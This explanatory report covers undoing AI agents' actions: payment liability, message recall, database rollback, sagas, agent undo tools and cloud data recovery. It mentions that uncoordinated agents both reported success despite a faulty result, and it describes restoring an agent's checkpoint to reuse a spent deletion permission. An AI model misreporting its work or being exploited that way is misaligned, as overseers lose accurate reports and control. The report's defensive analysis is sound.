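No American court or regulator appears to have settled the question. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association found that federal regulators and most states had issued no specific guidance on payments by agents. It said that buyers might be liable for their agents' mistakes, and called the position for credit cards "at best, unclear". The association's doubts carry some weight because its members would often save money if the exclusions applied.

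Courts may answer this question. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), the law firm's notes on a discussion held in June, records that participants expected litigation soon, some of it over agents that ran up large bills while pursuing exactly what the user had asked for.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports on a panel at The Clearing House's annual conference in November 2026, where a New York enforcement attorney wanted AI providers to bear the losses when agents exceed their instructions. That would give providers a reason to prevent mistakes, but somebody would still have to establish what the buyer had asked for. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an analysis by a British law firm, warns that people will be reluctant to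 trust agents if users pay for every mistake within an agent's permissions, and that useful services may become too expensive if providers pay for every unexpected result.

In the UK, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, and a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment if the customer reports it promptly and within 13 months. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026) acknowledges that the current regulations predate the development of AI. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents, but proposes no answer. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

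It is hard to decide whether a buyer consented to a particular payment when they approved only a goal. The Clifford Chance roundtable discussed a buyer who sets a maximum of £200 and an agent that finds the product for £202. The buyer might be delighted with the purchase or might have only £200. The Payments Association asked 100 senior finance and risk staff at UK online retailers who should pay after a clearer breach, in which an agent told only to research options makes a £2,000 purchase. Of those surveyed, 24 per cent said it depended on the circumstances and contracts, and 21 per cent wanted several parties to share the loss. The rest chose the AI provider (18 per cent), the payment company (15 per cent), the consumer (13 per cent) or the merchant (9 per cent).

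### Recording what the buyer wanted

In September 2026 Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that AI shopping changes what banks need to authenticate (PYMNTS, *Fed's Waller Says AI Shopping Changes What Banks Need to Authenticate*, 2026). To resolve a dispute over whether an agent bought the right thing, a bank needs to know that the right customer authorised the agent, and it also needs a record of the instructions.

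Mastercard has developed such a record, Verifiable Intent, which stores who authorised an agent and what it was allowed to buy. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Mastercard also introduced a virtual card for agents in September. Cardholders can limit the amount, restrict the agent to certain shops or require approval before each purchase. A spending limit would stop the £202 purchase automatically. When asked who would pay if an agent bought something outside its instructions, Mastercard pointed to the record and did not name anyone.

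Visa was still deploying Visa Intelligent Commerce, its own product for agents. The Payments Association reports that Visa, too, is moving towards recording what the buyer intended, so that the record can be used in later disputes.

In April 2026 American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, a promise to cover some mistakes made by agents. The Payments Association describes it as the first concrete commitment of this kind by a card network. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* apply only to American credit cards and to agents registered with the company. The agent must send American Express a statement, approved by the cardholder, of what to buy. If the purchase differs from that statement, the cardholder must first try to return the item where possible. American Express then covers the price and other reasonable charges that the error caused.

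The company may reject claims based on subjective instructions, such as a request for the "best" hotel. Its web page still lists the protection as coming "in the future", with the full terms and the list of registered agents to follow.

### The wrong concert ticket

Suppose Dana, who lives in Ohio, asks an agent to buy one ticket to Saturday's concert for no more than $200. On Monday evening the agent uses her debit card to buy a non-refundable $180 ticket to Friday's concert. Dana notices the mistake on Tuesday.

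The seller captured the payment when it emailed the ticket, so it can no longer void the payment. Dana asks for a refund or an exchange, but the seller can refuse because it supplied what the agent ordered. Buyers in the United States have no general right to cancel online purchases, and cancellation rights in the UK and the European Union usually exclude tickets for a fixed date. If the seller allows resale and Dana finds a buyer at $130, she loses $50.

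A chargeback is unlikely to succeed because the ticket arrived, it matches the order and the price is correct. Dana could report the purchase as unauthorised, but the seller can show an order in her name with the ticket sent to her email address. If she hid the agent's role from the bank, her claim would be misleading. If the seller had charged her twice or never sent the ticket, she would have an ordinary chargeback claim, whether she or the agent had placed the order.

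Under Regulation E, Dana's bank can argue that she gave the agent access to her card and had not told the bank to stop the agent's payments. If Dana replies that software is not a person, the bank can say that she made the purchase herself using a tool. It can add that she benefited, since the Friday ticket has some value. She would probably bear the full $180. Paying by credit card would not help much, because the bank could argue that the agent had at least apparent authority.

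The American Express protection would suit this case if it were in force and Dana had used an eligible card and a registered agent. The instruction she approved was for Saturday and the ticket is for Friday, so the error is easy to verify. She could claim the $180 after trying to return the ticket. If she had asked for "the best night", American Express might refuse the claim.

Dana's $200 limit didn't prevent the mistake because the wrong ticket cost $180. If the agent had needed her approval before checkout, she could have noticed the wrong date while canceling was still free.

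## Can a sent message be taken back?

Email and chat programs have buttons such as "undo", "recall", "unsend" and "delete for everyone". Gmail's undo button stops a message that has not left yet. Microsoft's recall deletes a delivered email from the recipient's mailbox. WhatsApp and Apple's iMessage delete a delivered message from the devices of everyone in the chat. They can do this because a single company runs each service at both ends.

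Suppose a company's AI agent emails an interview timetable to 12 people at 9:00 and attaches the staff salary list by mistake. Eight are employees, three are recruiters at another firm, and one is a job candidate with a Gmail address. At 9:20 an employee who has opened the attachment warns the personnel manager.

### A few seconds before sending

Gmail cannot recall sent messages and instead delays each one for a few seconds after the user clicks "Send", according to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*. During the delay, Gmail shows "Message sent" and an "Undo" button, although the message has not gone yet. Clicking "Undo" cancels the email and reopens it as a draft. The delay is five seconds by default, and users can extend it to 30, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*.

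A cancelled message never reaches anyone, so the recipients' email service doesn't matter. The Undo button can fail if the sender has connection problems. For agents, the larger difficulty is that the button depends on a person watching the screen. When an agent clicks "Send" in a browser, its principal has at most 30 seconds to notice a mistake, and when it sends through Gmail's programming interface, there is no delay.

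Scheduling a message gives the sender more time to cancel it. WhatsApp began releasing scheduled messages to all users in November 2026. The sender picks a time between 10 minutes and 14 days ahead. The app passes the encrypted message to WhatsApp's server, which delivers it even if the sender's phone is off. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches scheduled messages on Android and iOS* (2026) reports that senders can delete a waiting message without the recipient knowing. Google Messages, Signal and Telegram already had scheduling, as Steele (2026) notes in *WhatsApp catches up to Google Messages with scheduling*.

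### Deleting email from someone else's mailbox

Microsoft's older recall feature depended on the recipient's computer. The sender's copy of Outlook, Microsoft's email program, sent a deletion request as a second message, which had no effect unless the recipient had Outlook for Windows open. Even then, recall worked only on unread emails in the main inbox.

Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) describes the replacement, which runs on the company's servers:

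1. The sender chooses the email and asks for a recall, and Outlook sends a recall message to every recipient.
2. Software on the server intercepts the recall message and permanently deletes the original from the recipient's mailbox, even if the recipient has read it or moved it to another folder.
3. The email disappears from the recipient's phone and computer when they next synchronise with the mailbox.
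4. If a mailbox is unavailable, the software keeps trying for up to 24 hours. The sender receives a report with the result for each recipient.

An organisation can exempt emails that people have already read from recall. It can also set a maximum age for emails that can be recalled, from five minutes to ten years, with a default of 365 days, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024). By default, recipients aren't told when an email is deleted. Microsoft added optional notices because people who had read an email were puzzled when it vanished.

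Recall usually can't retrieve forwarded copies of an email. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that the software can recall copies that a mailbox forwards automatically within the organisation, but not copies that a person or an inbox rule forwards. If the organisation is preserving a mailbox for a lawsuit, people searching for evidence can still find the recalled email.

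Until August 2026, recall did not work on email sent to another organisation. Microsoft then began to allow it between organisations that both use Microsoft 365, its online office service. The receiving organisation must switch the feature on and add the sender's organisation to its list of trusted organisations. Otherwise the recall fails, and the sender gets a notice that the other organisation does not permit it, as Petri's *Exchange Online to Add Cross-Tenant Message Recall with Admin-Controlled Trust* reports. Email sent to an outside service such as Gmail or Proton still cannot be recalled. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) concludes that someone who sends company secrets to such an address "can do nothing about it".

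The receiving organisation has good reason to want that control. If a supplier could delete emails from its customers' mailboxes, it could remove a price quotation it no longer wanted to honour. The list therefore suits subsidiaries and close partners better than customers or strangers, who are often the recipients a company most wants to recall an email from.

### What the success rates count

Microsoft gives an average success rate of 40 per cent for the old version of message recall and over 90 per cent for the new one. In the same announcement, it also gives the old rate as "about 50%", but only the lower figure fits its claim that the new version is more than twice as effective.

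The 40 per cent success rate dates from a Microsoft conference in 2019. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) reports that users of Microsoft's online email service were then attempting 800,000 recalls a day. At that rate, about 480,000 failed daily. Microsoft based its comparison with the new version on several months of use by its own employees. These conditions are close to ideal for the feature, because the staff all work for one company and have their mailboxes on Microsoft's servers, so other organisations may do worse.

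A recall also counts as successful when the email leaves the mailbox, even if someone has read it. Suppose five of the eight colleagues had opened the salary list by 9:20. The old recall could have removed at most three copies, a success rate of 38 per cent. The new one could remove all eight, for a rate of 100 per cent, but the same five people would still know the salaries. Removing their copies is still worthwhile because, unless they have saved the attachment, they can't check a figure later or forward the email.

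The remaining four recipients are outside the company. If the recruiters' firm has not put the company on its list, the manager's recall reaches eight of the 12 recipients, or 67 per cent. Microsoft did not say whether its average includes failed attempts to recall email sent to outsiders.

### Deletion in chat services

When a WhatsApp user chooses "Delete for everyone", the app instructs the other people's devices to remove the message. Each device keeps its own copy of the chat, so each must receive the instruction and carry it out. WhatsApp warned that recipients might see the message before it was deleted, or if the deletion failed (MacRumors, 2017). The sender has 60 hours to delete a message, according to Palat in *WhatsApp lets you delete a message on Web*, up from seven minutes when the feature launched.

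Recipients see a note that the sender deleted a message, and may ask what it said. Deleting the message doesn't remove photos and videos that an iPhone has automatically saved to its photo library. In a group, an administrator can delete other members' messages, so a person in that role could remove an agent's message without access to the agent's account.

iMessage allows two minutes. Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone* warns that the recipient may still see the message if their device runs a system older than iOS 16 or its equivalents for other Apple devices. For 15 minutes the sender can instead edit the text, up to five times, but WHYY's *iPhone users can now edit and unsend text messages* points out that the recipient can see the history of changes. An edit is therefore a correction and doesn't hide what the sender first wrote.

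Even a company that runs both ends of a chat does not control everything on the recipient's phone. Many phones show the text of a new message in a notification, which a person can read without opening the chat, and phones may also store that text. 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages* describes a criminal case in which investigators recovered incoming messages from an iPhone's notification storage even after someone had deleted the Signal app. Apple fixed the fault in April 2026, and its update also removes copies that phones had already saved.

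The table shows whether a sender can still remove a message at various times after sending it. It assumes default settings, except that Gmail's undo period is set to 30 seconds. A "yes" means the sender can try, but the attempt may fail or someone may have already read the message.

| Time since the sender clicked "Send" | Gmail undo | iMessage | WhatsApp | Outlook recall from a colleague | Outlook recall from a Gmail address |
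|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 90 seconds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 minutes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 days | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 13 months | No | No | No | No | No |

### After someone has read it

A colleague who has read the salary list still knows what his boss earns after the email is deleted, and he can use the figure when he next asks for a raise. Disclosure to an outsider therefore makes exact restoration impossible, which is why it is the standard example of an irreversible effect. The sender often cannot find out whether anyone has read the message. An email marked "unread" may have been seen in a notification or a preview pane, and a person who forwarded it may not admit it.

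The sender can still limit the harm. A correction works well when the message was false or incomplete, if it reaches everyone who relied on the original, including anyone who got it secondhand. It would not help with the salaries, because they were correct.

The manager can ask the recruiters and the candidate to delete the file and confirm that they have not copied or shared it, but she cannot check their answers. A recruiter who wants to keep the company as a client has a reason to comply, and a confidentiality agreement may require him to. The candidate is about to negotiate a salary with the same company, and so has a reason to read the list before deleting it.

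Under EU and UK data protection law, sending personal data to the wrong person is a breach even if the recipient deletes it. But if the organisation that sent the data has good grounds to trust the recipient's assurance that it has been deleted, the risk to the people concerned may be low enough that the organisation does not have to report the breach to the regulator.

### Privileged documents

Courts go further for privileged documents, such as confidential advice from a lawyer. In American lawsuits, each side must give the other relevant evidence, a process called discovery, but it may withhold privileged material. With thousands of files to review, people sometimes hand over privileged ones by mistake.

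The federal courts' *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* lets a party that mistakenly hands over a privileged document notify the recipient and explain why the document is privileged. The recipient must then promptly return, destroy or set aside the document and any copies, and may not use or disclose the contents until the claim is resolved. It must also take reasonable steps to retrieve any copies it has passed on. If it disputes the claim, it can submit the document to the judge under seal.

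Disclosing a privileged document can waive the privilege even if the document is returned. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 502* (2012), a disclosure in a federal proceeding is not a waiver if it was inadvertent and the holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The drafting committee noted that screening documents with advanced software may count as a reasonable precaution, depending on the circumstances. A firm that let an agent send documents without screening would have a harder time showing that reasonable steps were taken to prevent the disclosure.

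The parties can avoid much of this argument in advance. A judge may order them to return privileged documents without any waiver, however careless the sender was. Without such an order, an agreement between the parties binds only them. Changes to the procedural rules in December 2025 encourage lawyers to use Rule 502 more. However, EDRM's *December 2025 Privilege Protection Amendments to Fed.R.Civ.P. 16 and 26* (2026) cautions that the rule's protection is not "bullet proof" and cites a case in which a party lost privilege because it had not shown that its precautions were reasonable.

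Suppose a law firm's agent gives the other side's lawyer a memo saying that the firm's client would pay $2 million to settle, and she reads it before the firm asks for it back. She must stop using it and cannot show it to the jury, but when the firm opens negotiations at $500,000, she will find it hard to forget that the client would pay four times as much. The rules limit what she may do with the information, a protection most senders don't have, but they don't restore the firm's bargaining position.

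Outside discovery, lawyers have a weaker duty. The American Bar Association's *Rule 4.4*, a model for state ethics codes, requires a lawyer who receives a document evidently sent by mistake to notify the sender. *New York City Bar Opinion on Receipt of Inadvertently Sent Documents* (Hricik, 2019) points out that the rule does not require the lawyer to return it. The candidate with the salary list is not a lawyer, so he or she does not even have the duty to notify the sender.

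### Posts, passwords and packages

When a message is published, there is no list of who received it, which was the personnel manager's last advantage. If the agent had put the salaries on the company's public website, she could have deleted the page within minutes, but search engines, archiving services and readers taking screenshots might already have copied it. She could have asked the larger services to remove their copies, but not the readers she couldn't identify.

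A leaked password is easier to deal with, because the company can make it worthless without getting it back. It sets a new password, logs out anybody who used the old one, and replaces the old one wherever else staff had reused it. This prevents further use but doesn't undo whatever an intruder did in the meantime, so the company also has to check its login records. Few other secrets, such as a patient's medical history, can be replaced like this.

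The publisher of a software package can withdraw a faulty version from the public download site, but computers that have already installed it keep their copies until their owners replace them. If the package contains a secret access key, the publisher must also cancel the key.

### Drafts and outboxes

A company can stage nearly any message, as a draft or in an outbox that it controls. This doesn't require the recipient's cooperation, so it works whether the recipient is a colleague, a customer or a stranger. Recall works only where the sender's service can reach the recipient's copy, and it prevents disclosure only if it happens before the recipient reads the message.

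A delay alone would not have stopped the salary list from being sent. The manager learned of the mistake from a colleague who had opened the attachment. If all 12 emails had waited in an outbox until 9:30, no colleague could have opened it and warned her before then. A person or software has to check the outbox during the delay. Software could, for instance, block any spreadsheet with a salary column from going to an outside address.

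Holding each message before sending it slows communication. A 30-second delay hardly matters for an email. A 10-minute delay is harmless for an interview timetable, but it adds an hour to a conversation in which the agent writes six replies. It would also make a login code that expires after five minutes useless, and delaying a warning about a gas leak that long would be dangerous.

Drafts that need a person's approval can take much longer. If the agent finishes one at six on Friday evening and the reviewer returns at nine on Monday, the draft waits 63 hours, and an offer in it may have lapsed by then. Reviewing 200 drafts a day at 30 seconds each would also take somebody an hour and 40 minutes. The company could save much of that time by reviewing only messages that go to outsiders or carry attachments, and letting the agent send routine notes to colleagues at once. The email with the salary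 list would have met both conditions for review.

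## What can a database or file system roll back?

An agent that changes its principal's own records can often undo the change without help from a bank, a shop or a recipient. Many file systems keep earlier versions, and a database can discard all of a transaction's changes until the transaction commits. After that, somebody has to restore the old values without destroying other people's later work.

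### A transfer between two accounts

Suppose a company's accounting database shows £10,000 in its current account and £1,500 in its payroll account, and an agent moves £4,000 from the first to the second. The database must subtract £4,000 from one balance and add it to the other. If the system crashed after subtracting the money but before adding it, the records would show a total of £7,500 instead of £11,500.

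A transaction prevents this by grouping the changes, so that either both take effect or neither does:

1. The agent's software opens a transaction and requests both changes.
2. The database makes the changes provisionally and logs the old values. Other users normally still see £10,000 and £1,500.
3. The database checks its rules, for instance that no balance may fall below zero.
4. If the checks pass, the database commits, and everyone sees £6,000 and £5,500. If a check fails or the system crashes first, the database rolls back to £10,000 and £1,500.

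Rolling back a transaction before it commits restores the database exactly, but doesn't undo anything outside it. If the agent emails the payroll clerk before the commit to say that the money has arrived, and then rolls back, the email stays in her inbox.

After a transaction is committed, a rollback command can't undo it. The company can restore a backup, which may also erase everyone else's later entries, or it can reverse the change with a new transaction that moves £4,000 back.

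Some tools prevent agents from rolling back changes. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool that lets agents send commands to SQLite, a small database found in many phones and apps. The tool committed each update before it returned a result, so a later rollback command found no open transaction. If an agent used this tool to send the two halves of the transfer separately, each half would be its own transaction, and a crash between them would leave £4,000 missing. A tool that took the whole transfer as a single request could avoid this.

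The researchers then tried a conditional reversal. They saved the old value before each update and later restored it only if the record still held the agent's value. In the example, the command would be "set the payroll balance to £1,500 if it is still £5,500". This worked when nobody else had changed anything and when somebody had changed a different record. When somebody had since changed the same record, the command did nothing, which kept the newer value but left a person to work out the correct one. Gray's method of adding back the difference would still work for a bank balance, but not for a customer's address.

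### When a colleague has edited the same file

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of handling the same problem in files. In each test, an agent edited a text file and software then tried to remove the edit. One method restored the whole file to its state before the agent's edit. Another did so only if nobody had changed the file since that edit.

The third method was a three-way merge. Suppose an agent rewrites paragraph 2 of a report, and a colleague then adds a sentence to paragraph 5. The software compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version. Any difference between the agent's version and the current one must be the colleague's work, so the software applies it to the original. Paragraph 2 returns to its old wording, and the new sentence stays in paragraph 5.

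The researchers tested each method in four situations, using four versions of a text file that differed in their characters and line endings, for 48 tests in all. The table shows three of the situations. In each situation, a given method produced the same result with all four versions of the file.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged since | Three-way merge |
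|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit | Removes the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits a different paragraph | Removes both edits | Keeps both edits | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Removes both edits | Keeps both edits | Keeps both edits |

In the fourth situation the software could not save a copy beforehand, so it withheld the agent's edit.

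These results don't show how often colleagues' edits overlap in a real office. The edits also came one after another, so the results don't cover simultaneous edits. A merge compares text without checking whether the result makes sense. If the agent had put a wrong price in paragraph 2 and the colleague had copied it into paragraph 5, the merge would correct the price in paragraph 2 but leave the wrong one in paragraph 5.

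### Tables, versions and browser tabs

Waghmare and Sufi also tried to undo changes made through six tools for SQLite and Git, which most software developers use to keep a history of their code. They tested 16 situations with two texts each.

In one situation, an agent created a database table, another user added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the new row. This happened in both tests. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that compared only the start and end states would have reported a perfect recovery. When the researchers added a check for new rows, the software blocked the deletion.

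Git users call a saved version a "commit", although, unlike a database commit, it leaves the earlier version available. The documented way to undo one is a "soft reset", which moves the project's history back by one version and leaves the files alone. In the ordinary case, this restored everything the researchers measured. It failed in two others:

- A developer was halfway through merging two lines of work when the agent made its commit. The reset brought back the files but lost the markers that tell Git a merge is under way. Without them, the developer's next commit would look like an ordinary change, and Git might later try to merge the same work again.
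- A colleague had made another commit after the agent's. The reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, because the command removes whichever version is latest. The colleague's file survived on disk. Checking first that the latest version was the agent's own prevented the mistake.

An agent that works through a web browser can also destroy a draft by closing a tab. The researchers put drafts into five kinds of editor, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. The browser's command for reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box exactly in Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox, but Safari showed an empty box. None of the three browsers recovered unsaved text from a rich editor, one with bold type and bullet points. Text that the page had saved on the computer after every change came back in all three.

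The researchers operated Safari differently from the other two browsers, which may partly explain the difference. Even so, whether closing a tab can be undone may depend on whether the page saves changes.

### Why a long task rarely fits into one transaction

An agent could in principle put its whole task into one transaction, so that its changes could be rolled back until it commits at the end. One difficulty is that databases often lock the records a transaction uses, so other users have to wait. An ordinary transaction takes milliseconds, but an agent may spend minutes deciding on its next step.

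*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of conventional locking on pairs of agents working with shared office records and cloud software. The agents deadlocked, each waiting for something the other had locked, an average of 0.81 times per trial. The software then had to cancel one agent's work and restart it. The pairs finished only 1.04 times as fast as they would have if the agents had worked one after the other.

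Many systems also cannot keep a change provisional. An engineer repairing a live cloud service has to apply a setting to see whether it helps, and the bookings in Gray's travel example take effect one by one.

### Sagas

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting database tasks that run long enough to delay shorter ones. The resulting series of smaller transactions is called a saga, and each transaction commits on its own. Every step *T* has a compensating step *C* that offsets it. The system guarantees that either all the steps succeed or it runs compensating steps to repair the partial result. If *T*₄ fails, the system runs *C*₃, *C*₂ and *C*₁, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

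Suppose an agent arranges a business trip in three steps:

| Step | Action | Compensating step | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Book a £400 flight | *C*₁: cancel the flight | The airline keeps a £60 fee |
| *T*₂ | Book a £300 hotel room | *C*₂: cancel the room | Nothing, if the agent cancels before the hotel's deadline |
| *T*₃ | Email the client the arrival time | **None** | The client knows the time and may have acted on it |

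If the hotel is full, *T*₂ fails and the software runs *C*₁. The company loses £60 but isn't left with an unwanted flight. If the agent had emailed the client before trying the hotel, it could only have sent a correction, and the client might already have moved another meeting. The agent should therefore send the email last, after every booking has succeeded.

A saga gives weaker protection than a transaction, even when every step has a compensation. Other people can see the intermediate results before they are undone. While the agent holds the last seat on a flight, another traveller may pay more to fly with a different airline, and she won't get that money back when the agent cancels. The compensation can also fail, for instance if the airline's website is down. The software must then keep trying, which is safe only if cancelling twice has the same effect as cancelling once.

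An agent doesn't always have to undo the whole saga. If the traveller asks for a different hotel after *T*₂, the agent can keep the flight. Zhai and colleagues propose rolling back only to just before the earliest step that conflicts with the new instruction. They tested this rule in 1,008 runs with simulated tools and a user who changed the instructions partway through. The quality of the results was statistically indistinguishable from that achieved by starting again, and the agents wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

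### Keeping track of what the agent has done

An agent can run the right compensations only if it has a reliable record of its earlier steps. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes software that keeps this record outside the language model, which may lose track of details during a long task. The paper's example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with a $5,000 budget and five bookings: two flights, two hotels and a train. The software stores the booking numbers, the cancellation deadlines and the dependencies between bookings. If one booking fails, it cancels the earlier ones that depend on it and has the agent plan again.

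Chang and Geng tested the design on four planning problems, not on real bookings. In one, friends have to collect people from an airport before a wedding, and at 1:00 pm an accident triples the travel times to and from the airport. The language model DeepSeek R1 responded by telling a driver named Pat to set off for the airport, although Pat had arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of events in this way could also miss a hotel booking that it needs to cancel.

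The researchers say that only their system handled the accident correctly, though they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible. They compare the systems mostly by discussing individual schedules and give no success rates. The examples are good evidence that the models of early 2025 needed an external record of past actions, but they don't show how often the researchers' system would succeed in canceling a flight or a hotel room.

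### Tools that prepare their own undo

Few agent systems can undo their own work. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". Most of the research it covers is about storing and retrieving information.

Lyu and colleagues build the undo into each tool before an agent uses it. Every tool that changes something has three parts:

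1. *Prepare* saves whatever the undo will need.
2. *Execute* makes the change.
3. *Reverse* restores the earlier state.

For a command that deletes a database, the first part copies the database's structure and contents, because no later program could reconstruct them without the copy.

The software is designed to let several agents work on the same system at once. It ranks the agents before they start. If a higher-ranked agent's change affects something a lower-ranked agent has already read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether it needs to correct its own work. If two changes arrive in the wrong order, the software reverses one and applies them again in the right order.

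In one test, an agent repaired several programs that were running a faulty version while a second agent set up a trial copy of one of them. Without coordination, the second agent copied the faulty version before the repair, yet both agents still reported success. With the new system, the second agent received a notice and corrected one setting. The two agents finished in 33 seconds, versus 50 when they worked one after the other.

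The researchers designed ten such pairs of tasks so that the agents would collide, and ran each pair ten times. Uncoordinated agents reached a correct result in only 13 per cent of the trials. With the new system, the pairs finished 1.4 times as fast as when the agents took turns, but correctness was about 5 per cent lower, because in five of the 100 trials an agent misjudged whether a change was relevant to its task.

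In a separate test with 71 tasks on a cloud system, another agent wrote the tools itself as they were needed. It wrote 25 tools and found a working reverse for all 12 that changed the system. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that could type any command. But the researchers attribute the improvement to the tools pointing agents towards likely faults, so it is weak evidence for the value of undo.

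This design has two limits in handling ordinary mistakes. The software deletes the saved copies when an agent's session ends, so a bookkeeper who found an error three days later could not use them to undo it. The software also cannot reverse sending an email or making a payment. It holds these actions until every higher-ranked agent has finished, which prevents the agents from working against each other, but nobody checks whether the payment is right.

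### Undo that lets an agent try again

Undoing a failed attempt can also help an agent succeed. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair cloud services without waiting for an engineer. Before each attempt, the software records the state of the service. An agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the software calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and failed machines. If the score is worse than before, the software undoes all the changes and the agent can try a different repair.

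The software keeps the changes in a stack and undoes the newest first. If an agent has stopped one program and then changed another's settings twice, the software reverses the second settings change, then the first, then restarts the stopped program. It refuses any command it has no way to undo. It also makes some commands safer, for example by moving a file to backup storage when an agent asks to delete it.

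The researchers tested the system on 13 repair problems in simulated cloud services, using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| What the agents could do | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undo a failed attempt and try again | 9 of 13 |
| Try again without undoing the failed attempt | 3 of 13 |
| Make only one attempt | 2 of 13 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because failed repairs left the service in a worse state. With only 13 problems, the exact percentages mean little, but a difference of six problems is large. The full system, which includes undo, took an average of 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

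A failed repair can harm customers before the software undoes it, despite the promise that the service will be left no worse off. In one of the researchers' examples, a bad repair raises the severity score from 15 to 30 before the software returns it to 15. The other agents never see the 30, but customers whose requests failed during the attempt would have noticed. The software would also keep a repair that corrupted customer records without setting off an alert, because the score would not reflect the damage.

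Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a command is still difficult to undo perfectly when it affects an outside system or data held inside an application. There is also little evidence from services with real customers. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) finds that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from software repositories and test environments.

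### Restoring the agent but not the bank account

Many agent programs save checkpoints of the agent's conversation and progress. If the agent crashes or makes a mistake, its user or the program can return it to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the agent's memory, but it doesn't reverse what the agent has already done elsewhere.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to send $500 to a man named Bob. The agent invents a reference number and makes the payment. It then contacts a service that Bob controls, and the service returns faulty data that crashes the agent. The program restores the checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent, which no longer remembers paying, sends another $500.

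Ordinary software would reuse the first reference number, and the bank could discard the duplicate. The restored agent generates a new number, so the bank treats the order as a new payment. Even the language model's most predictable setting doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in its calculations can still change the output.

The researchers tested this with a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten trials in which they restored it, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. They had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, so the test confirms how duplicates arise but doesn't measure how often they happen in practice. Users have reported related problems, including emails sent twice and repeated card charges, in all 12 agent programs the researchers surveyed.

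Restoring a checkpoint can also let an agent reuse a permission that it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data and gives the agent a single-use code. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to the moment it received the code and tells it to delete Bob's data. This worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the code was genuine. A server that kept a list of used codes rejected every attempt.

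Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent tried to pay Bob the same $500 again, the software would return the bank's original response without sending another payment. If the agent tried to pay somebody else, the software would block the request until someone explicitly chose to start a new course of action. The software would also warn the agent if it was about to reuse a spent permission.

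The researchers had not built this software, and the model making the comparison could misjudge a request. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends the idea by testing how five agent frameworks behave when they resume work and by providing a fix for the software that saves their checkpoints.

For payments, a company can also have ordinary software, instead of the agent, create each reference number from the supplier's name and the invoice number. The restored agent's second order then has the same reference as the first.

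## Can deleted cloud data be recovered?

Rolling back an unfinished transaction does not help if an agent deletes the whole database. Many companies rent their databases and file storage from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and an agent with the right credentials can delete either in seconds. Providers usually keep a recoverable copy for days or weeks, but some kinds of deletion leave no copy. A single command sometimes removes both the data and its backups.

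### Four protections

Suppose a car rental company keeps its signed contracts as files in cloud storage and its bookings in a cloud database. An agent might delete the contracts, overwrite the price list, erase a week of bookings or remove the entire database. No single protection covers all four mistakes.

Soft delete marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period. Programs can no longer open the data, but an employee can restore it until the period ends. Google Cloud also keeps the old contents of overwritten files. Microsoft does too, with some exceptions. For instance, overwriting a file in its archive storage permanently destroys the old contents.

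Version history, or versioning, saves the previous version of a file each time it changes. This suits the price list because the old versions need not expire. Microsoft keeps them until a person, a program or an automatic rule deletes them. An agent with permission to delete versions could erase the history too. Microsoft recommends adding soft delete, which keeps deleted versions recoverable for a set period. Amazon's file storage, S3, relies on versioning, which customers have to switch on.

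A snapshot copies a whole disk or database at one moment. If the company takes one at 3:00 each morning and the agent erases bookings at 14:40, restoring that day's snapshot loses any bookings made in the 11 hours and 40 minutes between.

Point-in-time recovery closes that gap. The provider stores a full copy of the database and a log of every later change. To recover the data, its software starts from the full copy and repeats the logged changes up to 14:39. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the hosting company Railway, describes a version that builds a second database beside the first. The company that lost the bookings can then copy them back without losing newer ones. The protection starts with the first full copy made after somebody enables it, so enabling it after an accident won't bring back the lost data.

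| Protection | What it can recover | What it misses |
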